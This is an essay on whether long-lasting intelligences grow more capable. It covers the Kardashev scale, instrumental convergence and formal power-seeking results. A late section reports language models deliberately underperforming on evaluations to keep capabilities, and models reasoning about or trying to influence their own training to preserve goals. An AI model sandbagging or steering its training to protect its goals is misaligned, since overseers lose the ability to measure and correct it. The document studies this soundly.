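# Whether an intelligence that lasts will grow more capable

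## The claim and what would make it true

Many writers on the far future expect an intelligence to become more capable if it survives long enough. It would learn more, command more energy and matter, and bring about outcomes that were once beyond it. Others expect it to level off, collapse, lose abilities it no longer uses, or choose to stop growing. Astronomers care about the answer because it affects what they look for. Philosophers and AI researchers care because the intelligence might be humanity, or a machine that humans build. Nobody has observed an old technological civilisation, so both sides argue from processes they can study in younger or simpler systems.

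In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) named the optimistic view the Intelligence Principle. It holds that "the maintenance, improvement and perpetuation of knowledge and intelligence" is the main force behind cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be ...". Dick asked what most intelligence in the universe is like today and concluded that it is "postbiological", meaning that it consists of artificial minds descended from the biological species that first built them.

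That answer needs three premises. The first is that some civilisations could be very old. Sun-like stars began to form about 12.5 billion years ago, and if intelligence usually takes about five billion years to evolve, roughly as it did on Earth, the earliest examples could have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. The second is that technological civilisations last. Dick's only example is humanity, which has had radio for about a century. Impacts large enough to bring down a civilisation may happen about every 300,000 years, and mass extinctions every few tens of millions of years. A civilisation that learned to deflect such threats, or settled space, might last for billions of years.

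The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that cultural evolution outpaces biological evolution and eventually produces something beyond biological minds. Dick admits that no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution exists, and relies instead on extrapolating current trends, above all in AI. If the extrapolation is right, a thousand years of computing would be enough. Because a civilisation might then last a billion years, Dick concludes that only one in a million is still biological. That figure restates the third premise as a ratio and is not a measurement.

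Dick argues that any society with the opportunity to improve its intelligence would take it, "or fail to do so at its own peril". The peril comes from competitors, so the argument is a reason to expect laggards to disappear where they have rivals, but it has little bearing on a society that has none. The words "to the extent" also make the principle hard to test, since a defender can read any long stagnation as proof that no further improvement was possible.

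The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, offered a more careful statement, the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", humanity will in time obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom counts institutions and techniques as technology along with machines. He reasons that research priorities affect the order in which capabilities are discovered much more than which ones are eventually discovered, because general progress makes even a neglected capability so easy to obtain that a tiny effort is enough.

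Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop with any amount of effort, or it might be feasible but never get built. The conjecture also assumes that development continues, and it might stop. A civilisation that obtains a capability may also never use it. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, drops Bostrom's words "important basic" and so extends the conjecture to every technological capability that physics allows.

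Dick posits a driving force, whereas Bostrom posits none and makes his conjecture conditional on development efforts continuing. Accepting the conjecture therefore leaves open whether those efforts will continue for thousands or millions of years, and what would keep them going.

### What counts as capability

Capability is the range of outcomes a system can bring about and how reliably it can do so. An optimisation process is one that repeatedly moves its surroundings toward a narrow set of outcomes; natural selection, learning and planning are examples. A lineage is a chain of systems in which each copies, descends from or was built by the one before. An intelligence persists if it or its line of successors continues to exist in some region, even after all the original individuals are gone.

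The last two definitions are deliberately broad. A lineage persists even if machines replace the species that built them, so Dick's postbiological civilisations count as survivors, although a biologist would record the species as extinct.

People who argue about growth rarely measure capability directly. They use stand-ins such as energy, knowledge or reproductive success, which can give conflicting rankings, as a comparison between a bacterium and a human society shows. An *Escherichia coli* cell growing in rich broth runs on about a picowatt, or 10⁻¹² watts. Humanity's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, 25 orders of magnitude more than the bacterium. Per kilogram of living body, though, the bacterium uses more power, roughly a thousand watts compared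 with tens of watts for humanity.

The gap is much smaller when measured by knowledge. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million base pairs, or about nine million bits. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan put the information held by contemporary civilisation at 10¹⁴ bits, about ten million times as much (quoted in Nielsen 2014, *What Kardashev Really Said*). Sagan's scale began at a million bits, which he assigned to a society more primitive than any well-known human one. A bacterium's genome therefore holds more bits than the society at the bottom of the scale. A count of bits measures how much information a system stores, but not what that information is good for.

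Fitness, the rate at which a type leaves copies or descendants in a given environment, reverses the ranking. *E. coli* can double in twenty minutes, while the human population would take about eighty years at its present growth rate. Fitness can also fall as capability rises. Bostrom, in a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*, notes that fertility has dropped sharply in high-income countries and that human reproductive preferences no longer maximise fitness.

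In this claim, "more capable" most nearly means able to achieve a wider range of outcomes. A bacterium can swim toward food, digest sugars, repair itself and divide. A human society can grow that bacterium in a flask, rewrite its genome or sterilise the flask, and it can also build dams and eradicate smallpox. But range has no natural unit, and a system with a wider range can be less reliable at what it does. The bacterium copies its genome with very few errors, while no society has found a reliable way to prevent war. If one system can do nearly everything another can and much more, it is clearly more capable. In other cases, there may be no fact about which is more capable.

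### The Kardashev scale

Energy is nonetheless the usual stand-in, because astronomers can hope to see it from a distance. In 1964 the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations into three types by the power they use. As Nielsen quotes the definitions, a Type I civilisation is close to the level Earth had reached by then, about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II can harness the output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Kardashev was asking which civilisations could send a signal strong enough for ordinary radio telescopes to detect.

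Sagan found the steps too coarse and proposed decimals, with Type 1.0 at 10¹⁶ watts, Type 1.1 at 10¹⁷ and so on. Each factor of ten in power adds a tenth to the type, which gives the formula now usually credited to Sagan:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10, where P is power in watts.

Humanity uses 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, so log₁₀ P is about 13.3 and K is about 0.73. K is zero at one megawatt, which Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) likens to the muscle power of a few blue whales or several thousand people. A single *E. coli* cell would score −1.8. Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the world's energy use would add only 0.03. The popular remark that humanity has not yet reached Type I refers to Sagan's version of the scale. Nielsen points out that humanity reached Type I long ago by Kardashev's own definition.

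Kardashev also estimated that it would take 3,200 years to reach Type II and 5,800 to reach Type III. Both estimates assume that energy use grows by 1% a year, a rate Kardashev did not derive. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, points out that the 1964 paper cites a forecast of 3 to 4% but adopts the more cautious 1%. Gurovich fits world energy data for 1965 to 2024 and finds growth of about 2% a year.

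A straight line fits the same sixty years equally well, which is more damaging. If growth follows the 2% curve, human power use matches the Sun's output around the year 3550. If it follows the line, which adds about 2.4 × 10¹¹ watts each year, that takes roughly 100,000 times the present age of the universe. Even Sagan's Type 1.0 is a little over 300 years away on the curve and about 41,000 on the line. Gurovich takes the data to refute any law of growth at a fixed rate. That seems too strong a conclusion from sixty years of data on one civilisation, and the paper reports that good and bad years cluster. But the data do not support such a law either, and a forecast of the distant future depends almost entirely on which shape of growth the forecaster picks.

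A second assumption, often made alongside the first, is that a civilisation's energy use grows with the region it can draw on. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2025) separates the two kinds of growth, and treats the Kardashev scale as a limit on what starlight can supply, without implying that any civilisation will reach it. The paper plots ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now. In one, people use resources from Venus to Neptune on about a third more energy than Earth uses today, and in two others energy use falls below the present level. The scenarios come from a check for internal consistency, so they have no probabilities attached, but they show that a civilisation could, without contradiction, expand its reach faster than its energy use.

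Greater efficiency can also lower a civilisation's K without reducing what it can do. About two-thirds of the world's energy supply ends up as waste heat, according to the Energy Institute, and an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. If electric cars replaced every petrol car, people could make the same journeys while humanity's K fell. K is therefore fair evidence of growing capability when it rises, but poor evidence against it when it stays flat.

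In a later paper, *Strategies of Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Kardashev (1980) defined a civilisation as a highly stable state of matter that gathers and analyses information to obtain qualitatively new information, and argued that it need not expand through space to do so. If a society that has stopped learning no longer counts as a civilisation, then all civilisations keep learning by definition, and an astronomer learns nothing from that statement about what is out there.

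### What is supposed to grow

Even with an agreed measure, "intelligence grows" can mean that an individual gains abilities over its lifetime. It can also mean that a lineage gains them, even if its individuals are no cleverer than their ancestors. For example, human societies went from stone tools to spacecraft during 100,000 years in which, by Dick's own account, the capacity of the human brain did not change.

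In a population of lineages, the average and the maximum can also rise while the typical lineage declines. Suppose a hundred isolated settlements start with a capability score of 1. Ages later, ninety-nine have slipped to 0.9 and one has reached 50. The maximum has risen fiftyfold and the average by about 39%, although almost every settlement has declined. Human history is somewhat like this. Bostrom grants that whole regions have stagnated or regressed for long periods, but still finds the overall rise in technology unmistakable, because other societies carried on where the failed ones left off. Dick's claim needs much stronger support than Bostrom's, because it is about the majority of intelligences rather than only the most advanced.

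The claim may also mean that a lasting intelligence must grow more capable, or only that it tends to. Given enough time, the tendency is supposed to become a necessity. Bostrom gives the reasoning in a discussion of civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover. If every cycle carries some chance of a breakout, either up to a much higher level or down to extinction, the pattern will almost surely end unless that chance shrinks toward zero fast enough. With a constant 1% chance per cycle, fewer than one civilisation in a hundred is still cycling after 500 rounds. If the chance starts at 1% and halves each cycle, about 98% never break out. Even when a breakout is nearly certain, it could be extinction rather than a rise to a higher level.

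Growth up to a ceiling is a different prediction from growth without limit, though writers seldom say which they mean. The completion conjecture, taken literally, points to a ceiling. If the list of basic capabilities is finite, a civilisation that has obtained them all can build more of everything but has no new kinds of capability left to gain. Kardashev raised the same possibility for science. If the fundamental laws are few and soon known, only quantitative growth remains, and he thought this could end in extinction through boredom and loss of interest. He judged the problem remote because so many basic questions were still open.

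The claim that intelligences grow more capable as they last is easily confused with the claim that only capable ones last. In a galaxy where no civilisation ever improved but the more capable ones were better at surviving disasters, nearly all the survivors after a billion years would be highly capable. An astronomer who met them would see the same thing if they had grown more capable over time. The difference matters to anyone asking about one particular intelligence, such as humanity, because the better survival odds of capable civilisations give it no reason to expect that it will improve.

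The filter can also select against high capability. Suppose each modest civilisation has, in any century, a 1% chance of rising to a high level and a 1% chance of dying out, and no high-level civilisation ever falls back. If high-level civilisations die out at 0.5% a century, the survivors are eventually almost all high-level. If they die out at 5% a century, modest civilisations keep rising but face more danger once they do, and the mix settles at three modest survivors for every high-level one and stays there however long the galaxy lasts.

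The claim depends partly on whether greater capability makes survival more or less likely, and Bostrom gives reasons for both. The gravest threats to humanity come from its own technology, such as engineered pathogens or superintelligent machines, whereas it has survived natural hazards for tens of thousands of years. Yet better medicine, better foresight and settlements around other stars might sharply cut the risk for a civilisation that got through the dangerous period.

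### What could raise, hold or lower it

Several processes could raise capability. An agent that reasons about how to reach its goal will often find that knowledge, resources and its own survival help, whatever the goal is. This idea, known as instrumental convergence, applies only if the agent plans ahead and gaining more is worth the effort. Rivalry could also raise capability. Bostrom observes that when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. Useful knowledge also accumulates, provided each generation can pass on what it learned faster than it forgets. Chance alone might raise the maximum capability, since lineages that start near the lowest workable level have more room to drift up than down.

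Other processes would keep capability from growing. Physics limits energy and computation, and discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out. An intelligence may have a goal it can fully satisfy with modest means, or it may choose to stop growing. That choice is hard to sustain when it has rivals. A singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top and no challenger, faces no such outside pressure, and Bostrom suggests that surveillance and policing might protect it from internal revolt.

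Capability can fall when a society loses the people, institutions or energy supply that keep its techniques alive, and extinction reduces it to zero. It can also fall without a disaster, because selection favours simpler types when they copy themselves faster than more able ones, and abilities that use more resources than they bring in tend to disappear from a lineage. A lineage can change the circumstances that determine how strong these processes are. Rivals who race for better technology also build weapons that could destroy them both, and a singleton that stopped the race would remove one of the main reasons to keep improving.

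## Growth as a means to other goals

A doctor looking for a cure and a candidate running for office want different things, but both would do better with more money, better information and good health. The best-known argument that lasting intelligences will grow starts from this observation. It assumes only that an agent has a goal and can plan for it, so the agent need not value growth for its own sake.

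The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that a machine pursuing a goal has reason to study and improve its own workings, because a better version would reach the goal more reliably. It also has reason to express its preferences as a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, and to guard that function against change, because a version with different preferences would pursue different outcomes. Omohundro allows that some exceptional systems would want to modify their own utility functions. He argues that machines will also tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls all these tendencies "drives" and expects them to appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

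In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named instrumental convergence and thought "drive" a misleading word for it. Few people feel a drive to fill in their tax return, but most do it because failing to would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. Bostrom lists five goals that help with most others: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He also holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so convergence is one of the few ways to predict what an unfamiliar mind will do.

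Bostrom's discussion of resources comes closest to predicting endless growth. He argues that we shouldn't assume a singleton with no rivals would stop acquiring resources once it could comfortably run its own mind, because advanced technology can turn matter and energy to almost any purpose and expansion would take few resources to start. A single successful self-copying probe could begin the colonisation of much of the reachable universe. Even a mind that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to compute better plans for the planet or to defend it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking its count for as long as it had no better use for the resources, though each check would add less assurance than the last.

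Bostrom also gives reasons why an agent might stop growing. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need for knowledge of its own. A singleton might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it, because developing it would take more resources than it is worth, or because rebels could turn it against the singleton. In all these cases, the drawbacks of growth can outweigh its benefits, and much of the later debate is about whether the thesis can predict anything once those drawbacks are taken into account.

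### From useful to pursued

Bostrom argues that certain things would help with most goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that this inference is unreliable. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest to one of them.

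Another philosopher, Gallow, reaches a similar conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* without appealing to scruples. Gallow would find being a billionaire useful but is unlikely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to him than the wealth. Some people reply that acquiring such things would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are minor is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is only partly right, because much of the drawback of acquiring resources is that it uses up other resources, and better technology reduces that use whatever the agent wants.

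Thorstad also objects that wanting some resources or power does not imply wanting a great deal of them. Most people seek some money, but few seek a fortune at serious expense to others, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world, partly because the prospect does not appeal to them. Thorstad is writing about whether AI systems would permanently take power from humanity, and a mild desire for resources is not enough to show that they would. The claim that intelligences keep growing faces a similar problem, because it requires agents that keep adding capability long after they have enough for their present projects.

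The argument also depends on what it means for a step to advance a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) considers two accounts, one based on whether an action makes the goal more likely to be achieved and the other on how well the action fits the goal, and concludes that either one weakens the case for dangerous convergence. The formal work is an attempt to show how much follows from a version of the first account.

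### Counting goals

"Almost any goal" is hard to test until someone says how to count goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do this for Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning. The model has a finite set of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. A reward function R, which stands for the agent's goal, gives each state a number. The agent maximises its total reward, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ as much as one now, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If V*(s) is the best total available from state s, then

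POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over reward functions of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The subtraction removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is roughly the reward per step that an agent could expect from this state if its goal were chosen at random.

In the paper's main example, an agent stands at a fork and can go left, go right or shut down. Shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one and must leave the other after a single step. With rewards drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Each state in the right-hand room has a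 power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The left-hand state where the agent can stay falls in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

To generalise beyond one way of choosing rewards at random, Turner and colleagues compare lists of options. An option is a record of how often the agent would visit each state if it followed some fixed plan, with later visits discounted. One list "contains a copy" of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every item on the second list into an item on the first. From its settling state on the left, the agent can stay forever or alternate between the two states. After relabelling, both options also exist on the right, where the agent can also move to the other state and stay there. The right-hand list therefore contains a copy of the left-hand list, but not vice versa.

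The main results follow from this comparison. For any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its numbers to the states give the right-hand state more power as give the left-hand state more. If the agent cannot reach the two rooms by another route, going right is also optimal under at least as many reassignments as going left. Individual reward functions can still favour the left or shutdown. The theorem compares options only in pairs, so although neither the left alone nor shutdown alone can be optimal under more reassignments than the right, the two together can be.

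The tendency is modest in a world this small. If only the agent's long-run average reward counts, and the rewards are again independent and even, going right is best for about 47% of reward functions, going left for 29% and shutting down for 24%. The tendency strengthens as the world gets larger. With a thousand other states to settle in, shutting down would be best for about one reward function in a thousand. Turner and colleagues make the same point with the video game Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of futures possible.

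These theorems apply to agents that choose optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They also point out that designers try to choose good reward functions, so the reassignments are not equally likely in practice.

Thorstad's best objection to this way of counting is a variation on the fork. It replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, its list of options contains a copy of the list for either room, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If that prediction is right, designers could avoid the danger by offering AI systems a Dreamland.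 But if a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

Thorstad adds that the reassigned goals may not be ones the agent could easily have had. A person who would help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. If the values the person places on these four outcomes were shuffled, most arrangements would rank a crime highest. This doesn't mean the person is kind by luck, because the process that formed their values made those arrangements unlikely. Training may do the same for a machine.

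This objection is weaker for a distant civilisation than for a machine, because engineers can inspect how a machine was trained. An astronomer who knows nothing about a civilisation's goals has some excuse for giving all possible goals equal weight. But the astronomer still has to decide which states count as different, and Dreamland shows that the prediction can depend on that decision. A civilisation that withdrew into a rich virtual world could keep many options open while doing very little outside it.

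### Power as a set of prospects

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the states and step-by-step rewards. His agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each plan produces a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. The agent has more power at a position in the tree when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries there.

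Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw must favor no outcome in advance, give every range of utility functions a nonzero probability, and make it almost certain that the agent cares about something. A kind of power is a *weakly* convergent goal if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the one with less, *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the position with more, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every way of drawing the utility function that meets the conditions.

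The simplest way to compare power is by inclusion, where one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. According to Tarsney's Proposition 1, power in this sense is a strictly but not absolutely convergent goal. Extra lotteries cannot hurt the agent, and for some utility functions, one of them is the best option. Other agents gain nothing, because the extra lotteries give more probability to outcomes they do not want.

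Proposition 2 concerns interiority, a stricter relation in which the smaller set lies wholly inside the larger one without touching its boundary. Suppose an agent can give three outcomes any probabilities it likes, as long as none falls below 30%. If the minimum drops to 20%, the new set surrounds the old one, and the highest probability the agent can give its favorite outcome rises from 40% to 60%. Every agent that is not indifferent among the outcomes gains, so power in this sense is absolutely convergent. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to this, because they help with nearly any project.

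The gain also means that an agent would accept some small probability of a bad outcome for the chance to reach a position that is better in this sense. Proposition 2 does not specify how small that probability must be, and it could be minute for an agent that is already nearly satisfied.

Survival fits the framework with a little idealisation. A dead agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever would happen without it. A living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others to choose from.

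The case for knowledge rests on a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in the 1960s: free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent could always ignore what it learned and act as it would have anyway, so looking first cannot make its prospects worse. In Tarsney's terms, information can only add to the set of available lotteries. If a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, a free look raises the chance of winning from 50% to 100%. If there is a prize behind both doors, the look is worth nothing, because the agent wins either way. Good's theorem therefore supports learning only while the agent has decisions that the answers might improve.

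The theorem can also fail when other parties can foresee what the agent will do with its knowledge. In Gallow's example, a machine that wants only paperclips will later choose whether to hand over one clip. Someone who has read its program has already predicted the choice, and gave it 100 clips if they predicted that it would hand over the one. The machine can pay 90 clips now to avoid hearing the prediction. Gallow assumes that it follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act you would be most glad to learn you had chosen. If the machine hears the prediction, it will keep its clip, so it expects that the predictor foresaw this and gave it nothing. If it stays ignorant, it will hand over the clip and can expect a net gain of 9, so it pays the 90. Gallow says that the same points hold, with adjustments, for the rival causal decision theory. Predictors this good may be rare,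 but software minds would be easier to read than brains.

### Options that power cannot rank

Real choices rarely meet the conditions for inclusion or interiority, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore tries a looser comparison, based on how much an agent can do regardless of which outcomes it can bring about. One position has at least as much power as another if its lotteries include all of the other's after some relabelling of the outcomes. By Proposition 3, power in this sense is only weakly convergent.

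The reason is that extra options can make no difference. For example, suppose one path gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, the first with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the second with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of A and B turns the first path's lottery into one of the second path's two, so the second path counts as more powerful. But agents that prefer A to B always take the first path, and agents that prefer B to A always take the second. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is equally likely to take either path. Strict convergence returns if the relabelled set lies entirely inside the larger one, as Tarsney proves in Proposition 4.

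He also proves that no comparison of this kind can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others is certain to avoid the one it hates in the first position, and has about a 0.92 chance of avoiding it in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has about a 0.11 chance of getting it in the first position and a 0.25 chance in the second. Predicting which position an agent will choose therefore requires some idea of how easy it is to please.

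Tarsney replies to the sceptics that the problem shrinks when an agent could gain enough power. Absolute power would let an agent bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent could do better in any other position. Because expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, a position close to absolute power is almost as attractive. The theorems are therefore more predictive for agents with a good chance of reaching such a position. They predict little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people cannot hope to come close to absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

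The reply supports the case for growth only while an agent is working towards a dominant position, when it might accept large sacrifices and risks to get there. A singleton that could already bring about whatever it wanted would have no reason of this kind to become more capable, because it could choose from every possible lottery and so could not add to its options.

### Which convergent goals survive

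Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but ends up with a shorter list of convergent goals than Bostrom's. If the agent makes a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either one. Some acts become more likely to be preferred than others only when the agent has more than two options or makes a series of choices.

With three or more acts available, the agent is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An act with a nearly certain result has an expected utility close to the value of one world, which may be very high or very low. The expected utility of an act with many possible results is an average over many worlds and usually falls in the middle, so such an act is less often the best. In the case Gallow illustrates, the agent chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias may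 even work against growth, because an agent that improves its own mind cannot easily foresee what the improved mind will choose, so enhancement may leave more to chance.

An agent with random desires will also probably prefer to keep them. Suppose it can either keep its present desires and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead it to choose the first prize. Keeping its desires gives it whichever of two outcomes it now values more, while changing them gives it a third outcome, in which it has the first prize and new desires. If the values it now assigns to these three outcomes are independent and random, the better of the first two beats the third two times in three.

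By the same arithmetic, an agent with random desires is more likely to prefer acts that leave more choices for later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, and it values all ten independently, waiting is the better plan nine times in ten. Gallow stresses that this is not a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise gives it the same choice again. All else equal, an agent would prefer to pull the trigger under many random sets of desires, because most of the plans open to it begin that way.

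That conclusion is strange enough to cast doubt on the set-up. Gallow's worlds include the agent's own choices, and his agents' desires are random, so each world's value is unrelated to any other's. But an agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds with a million paperclips about equally, however it got them. Gallow and Tarsney disagree mostly because Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes, which they can often reach by several routes, while Gallow's may care about every step along the way. Tarsney's results are the better guide if most lasting intelligences have goals about how the world ends up. If they care as much about how they live and what they refuse to do, we can infer much less about what they will do from the fact that power is useful.

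Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal has not neglected the means to any goal it still has. This may show that dropping a goal is not irrational. But an agent that plans ahead by its present goals can still foresee that dropping them would leave them unfulfilled, and may therefore act to keep them.

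### Where an agent stops

A constructed example shows how the price of growth can decide the matter. Suppose an agent with capability c achieves its one goal with probability 1 − e^(−c). Success is worth 1, and each unit of capability costs k on the same scale. The agent's net gain is

1 − e^(−c) − kc.

A small increase in c raises the chance of success by e^(−c) per unit, so the agent keeps growing while e^(−c) is greater than k and stops at c = ln(1/k). If k is 0.001, it stops at about 6.9, with a success rate of 99.9% and a total deduction for growth of about 0.007. If k is 1 or more, it never starts growing. This is consistent with every result about free options and free information, because this agent's options are not free.

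If each unit of capability adds 1 to the value the agent gets, however many units it already has, the next unit always adds more value than the agent gives up to acquire it, so the agent never stops acquiring more. Under other assumptions, the agent acquires some capability and then stops.

| Value of capability c | Cost of capability c | Where the agent stops if k = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−c) | kc | about 6.9 |
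| ln(1 + c) | kc | 999 |
| c | kc | never |
| c | kc²/2 | 1,000 |

The logarithmic value in the second row has no upper limit, but the agent still stops growing because the value of one more unit eventually falls below its price. Endless growth at a fixed price therefore requires the next unit to always be worth at least that price, and a goal that the agent can never fully satisfy doesn't guarantee this. In the last row, the value never tapers off and the price keeps rising.

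An agent with a bounded goal can keep growing if each unit of capability takes fewer and fewer resources to add. If this requirement, k, drops by 2% a year, the stopping point in the first row rises by about 0.02 a year. After roughly 340 years the agent has doubled its capability, and its chance of success has gone from 99.9% to 99.9999%. Bostrom's paperclip tester is such an agent. It keeps growing to remove a doubt that hardly matters. The growth stops if k stops falling or if the agent finds a better use for its resources.

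The longer an agent must wait between investing and benefiting, the more discounting lowers its stopping point. Suppose the agent invests now, succeeds or fails T years later, and discounts the future at a rate r per year. It then stops at ln(1/k) − rT. At 3% a year and k = 0.001, a goal a century away justifies about 3.9 units, and one more than about 230 years away justifies none. Bostrom observes that discounting alone need not end expansion. A probe launched 100 million years from now has a tiny present value, but the resources it will use are discounted too, and the comparison between them will be the same at launch as it is today.

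Patience matters even more to an agent whose goal is to last. Suppose it earns one unit of income in each century it survives, spends kc of that on security and dies with probability e^(−c) per century. It lasts e^c centuries on average, so its expected total income after security spending is (1 − kc)e^c. With k = 0.001, this is greatest at c = 999, which means spending 99.9% of its income on security. If the agent discounts the future by just 1% a century, the best c falls to about 11.5, and security takes little more than 1% of its income. So if two intelligences have the same technology and nearly the same goal, one could want almost ninety times as much capability as the other only because it cares slightly more about the far future.

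The same reasoning can lead an agent to reduce its capability. If k is the amount of resources needed to keep a unit of capability for as long as the goal requires, an agent in the first row that begins with 10 units will give up about three. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

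### Signs of instrumental goals in language models

AI researchers have begun to find this kind of reasoning in language models, though mostly about protecting goals or abilities rather than gathering resources. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests that Apollo Research ran in 2025, before OpenAI released the model. GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose in an evaluation to avoid losing capabilities that would help it with a long-term goal. This is close to what Omohundro predicted, except that the goals in the instructions strongly influenced the model's deceptive behaviour. The result is therefore better evidence that a model can work out what a goal requires than that it will have such a goal without being given one.

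A later paper, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), examined transcripts from Apollo's standard behavioural tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. In settings that mentioned neither training nor future models, GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, that training might reinforce whatever it did now. In some cases it reasoned that a misaligned action would make similar actions more likely later, or asked itself what kind of agent it wanted to be, and took this into account in deciding how to act. GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that this kind of reasoning, which they call update-aware reasoning, could also preserve bad goals.

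OpenAI describes similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful behaviour. The model sometimes avoided actions that training might reinforce, and sometimes asked the developer to exclude its output from training or give it a negative reward. In other cases it considered what training might reinforce and took the action anyway.

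These models were trying to influence their successors, so this is goal preservation across a lineage, where it matters most for a long-lived intelligence. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behavior grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, together with elaborate reasoning about the training process, so it may not have begun as a plan to protect anything. The steps the models took, such as answering badly on a test or adding a request to an output, also used almost no resources. In the constructed example they correspond to a k close to zero, where even a weak preference is enough to produce action. They don't show how much a model would give up to protect its goals when doing so took substantial resources.

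## Whether lasting systems become agents, and whether intelligence becomes their goal

The argument that an intelligence will grow as a means to its other goals applies only to agents, which are systems that act on a model of the world to reach goals in varied circumstances. A pocket calculator has no reason to seek resources, however long it lasts. A lasting intelligence will therefore grow by this route only if it is an agent or becomes one. Some writers expect lasting systems to drift toward agency. A few also expect intelligence itself to become the goal. An agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake would have no modest aim to satisfy, and so no obvious point at which to stop growing.

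### Money pumps

The best-known argument for a drift toward agency starts with a series of bad trades. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent to swap anything for something it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again, is three cents poorer, and will make the same trades again. After a thousand rounds it has lost $30. Philosophers call this a money pump, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses such cases to defend the standard conditions on rational preference.

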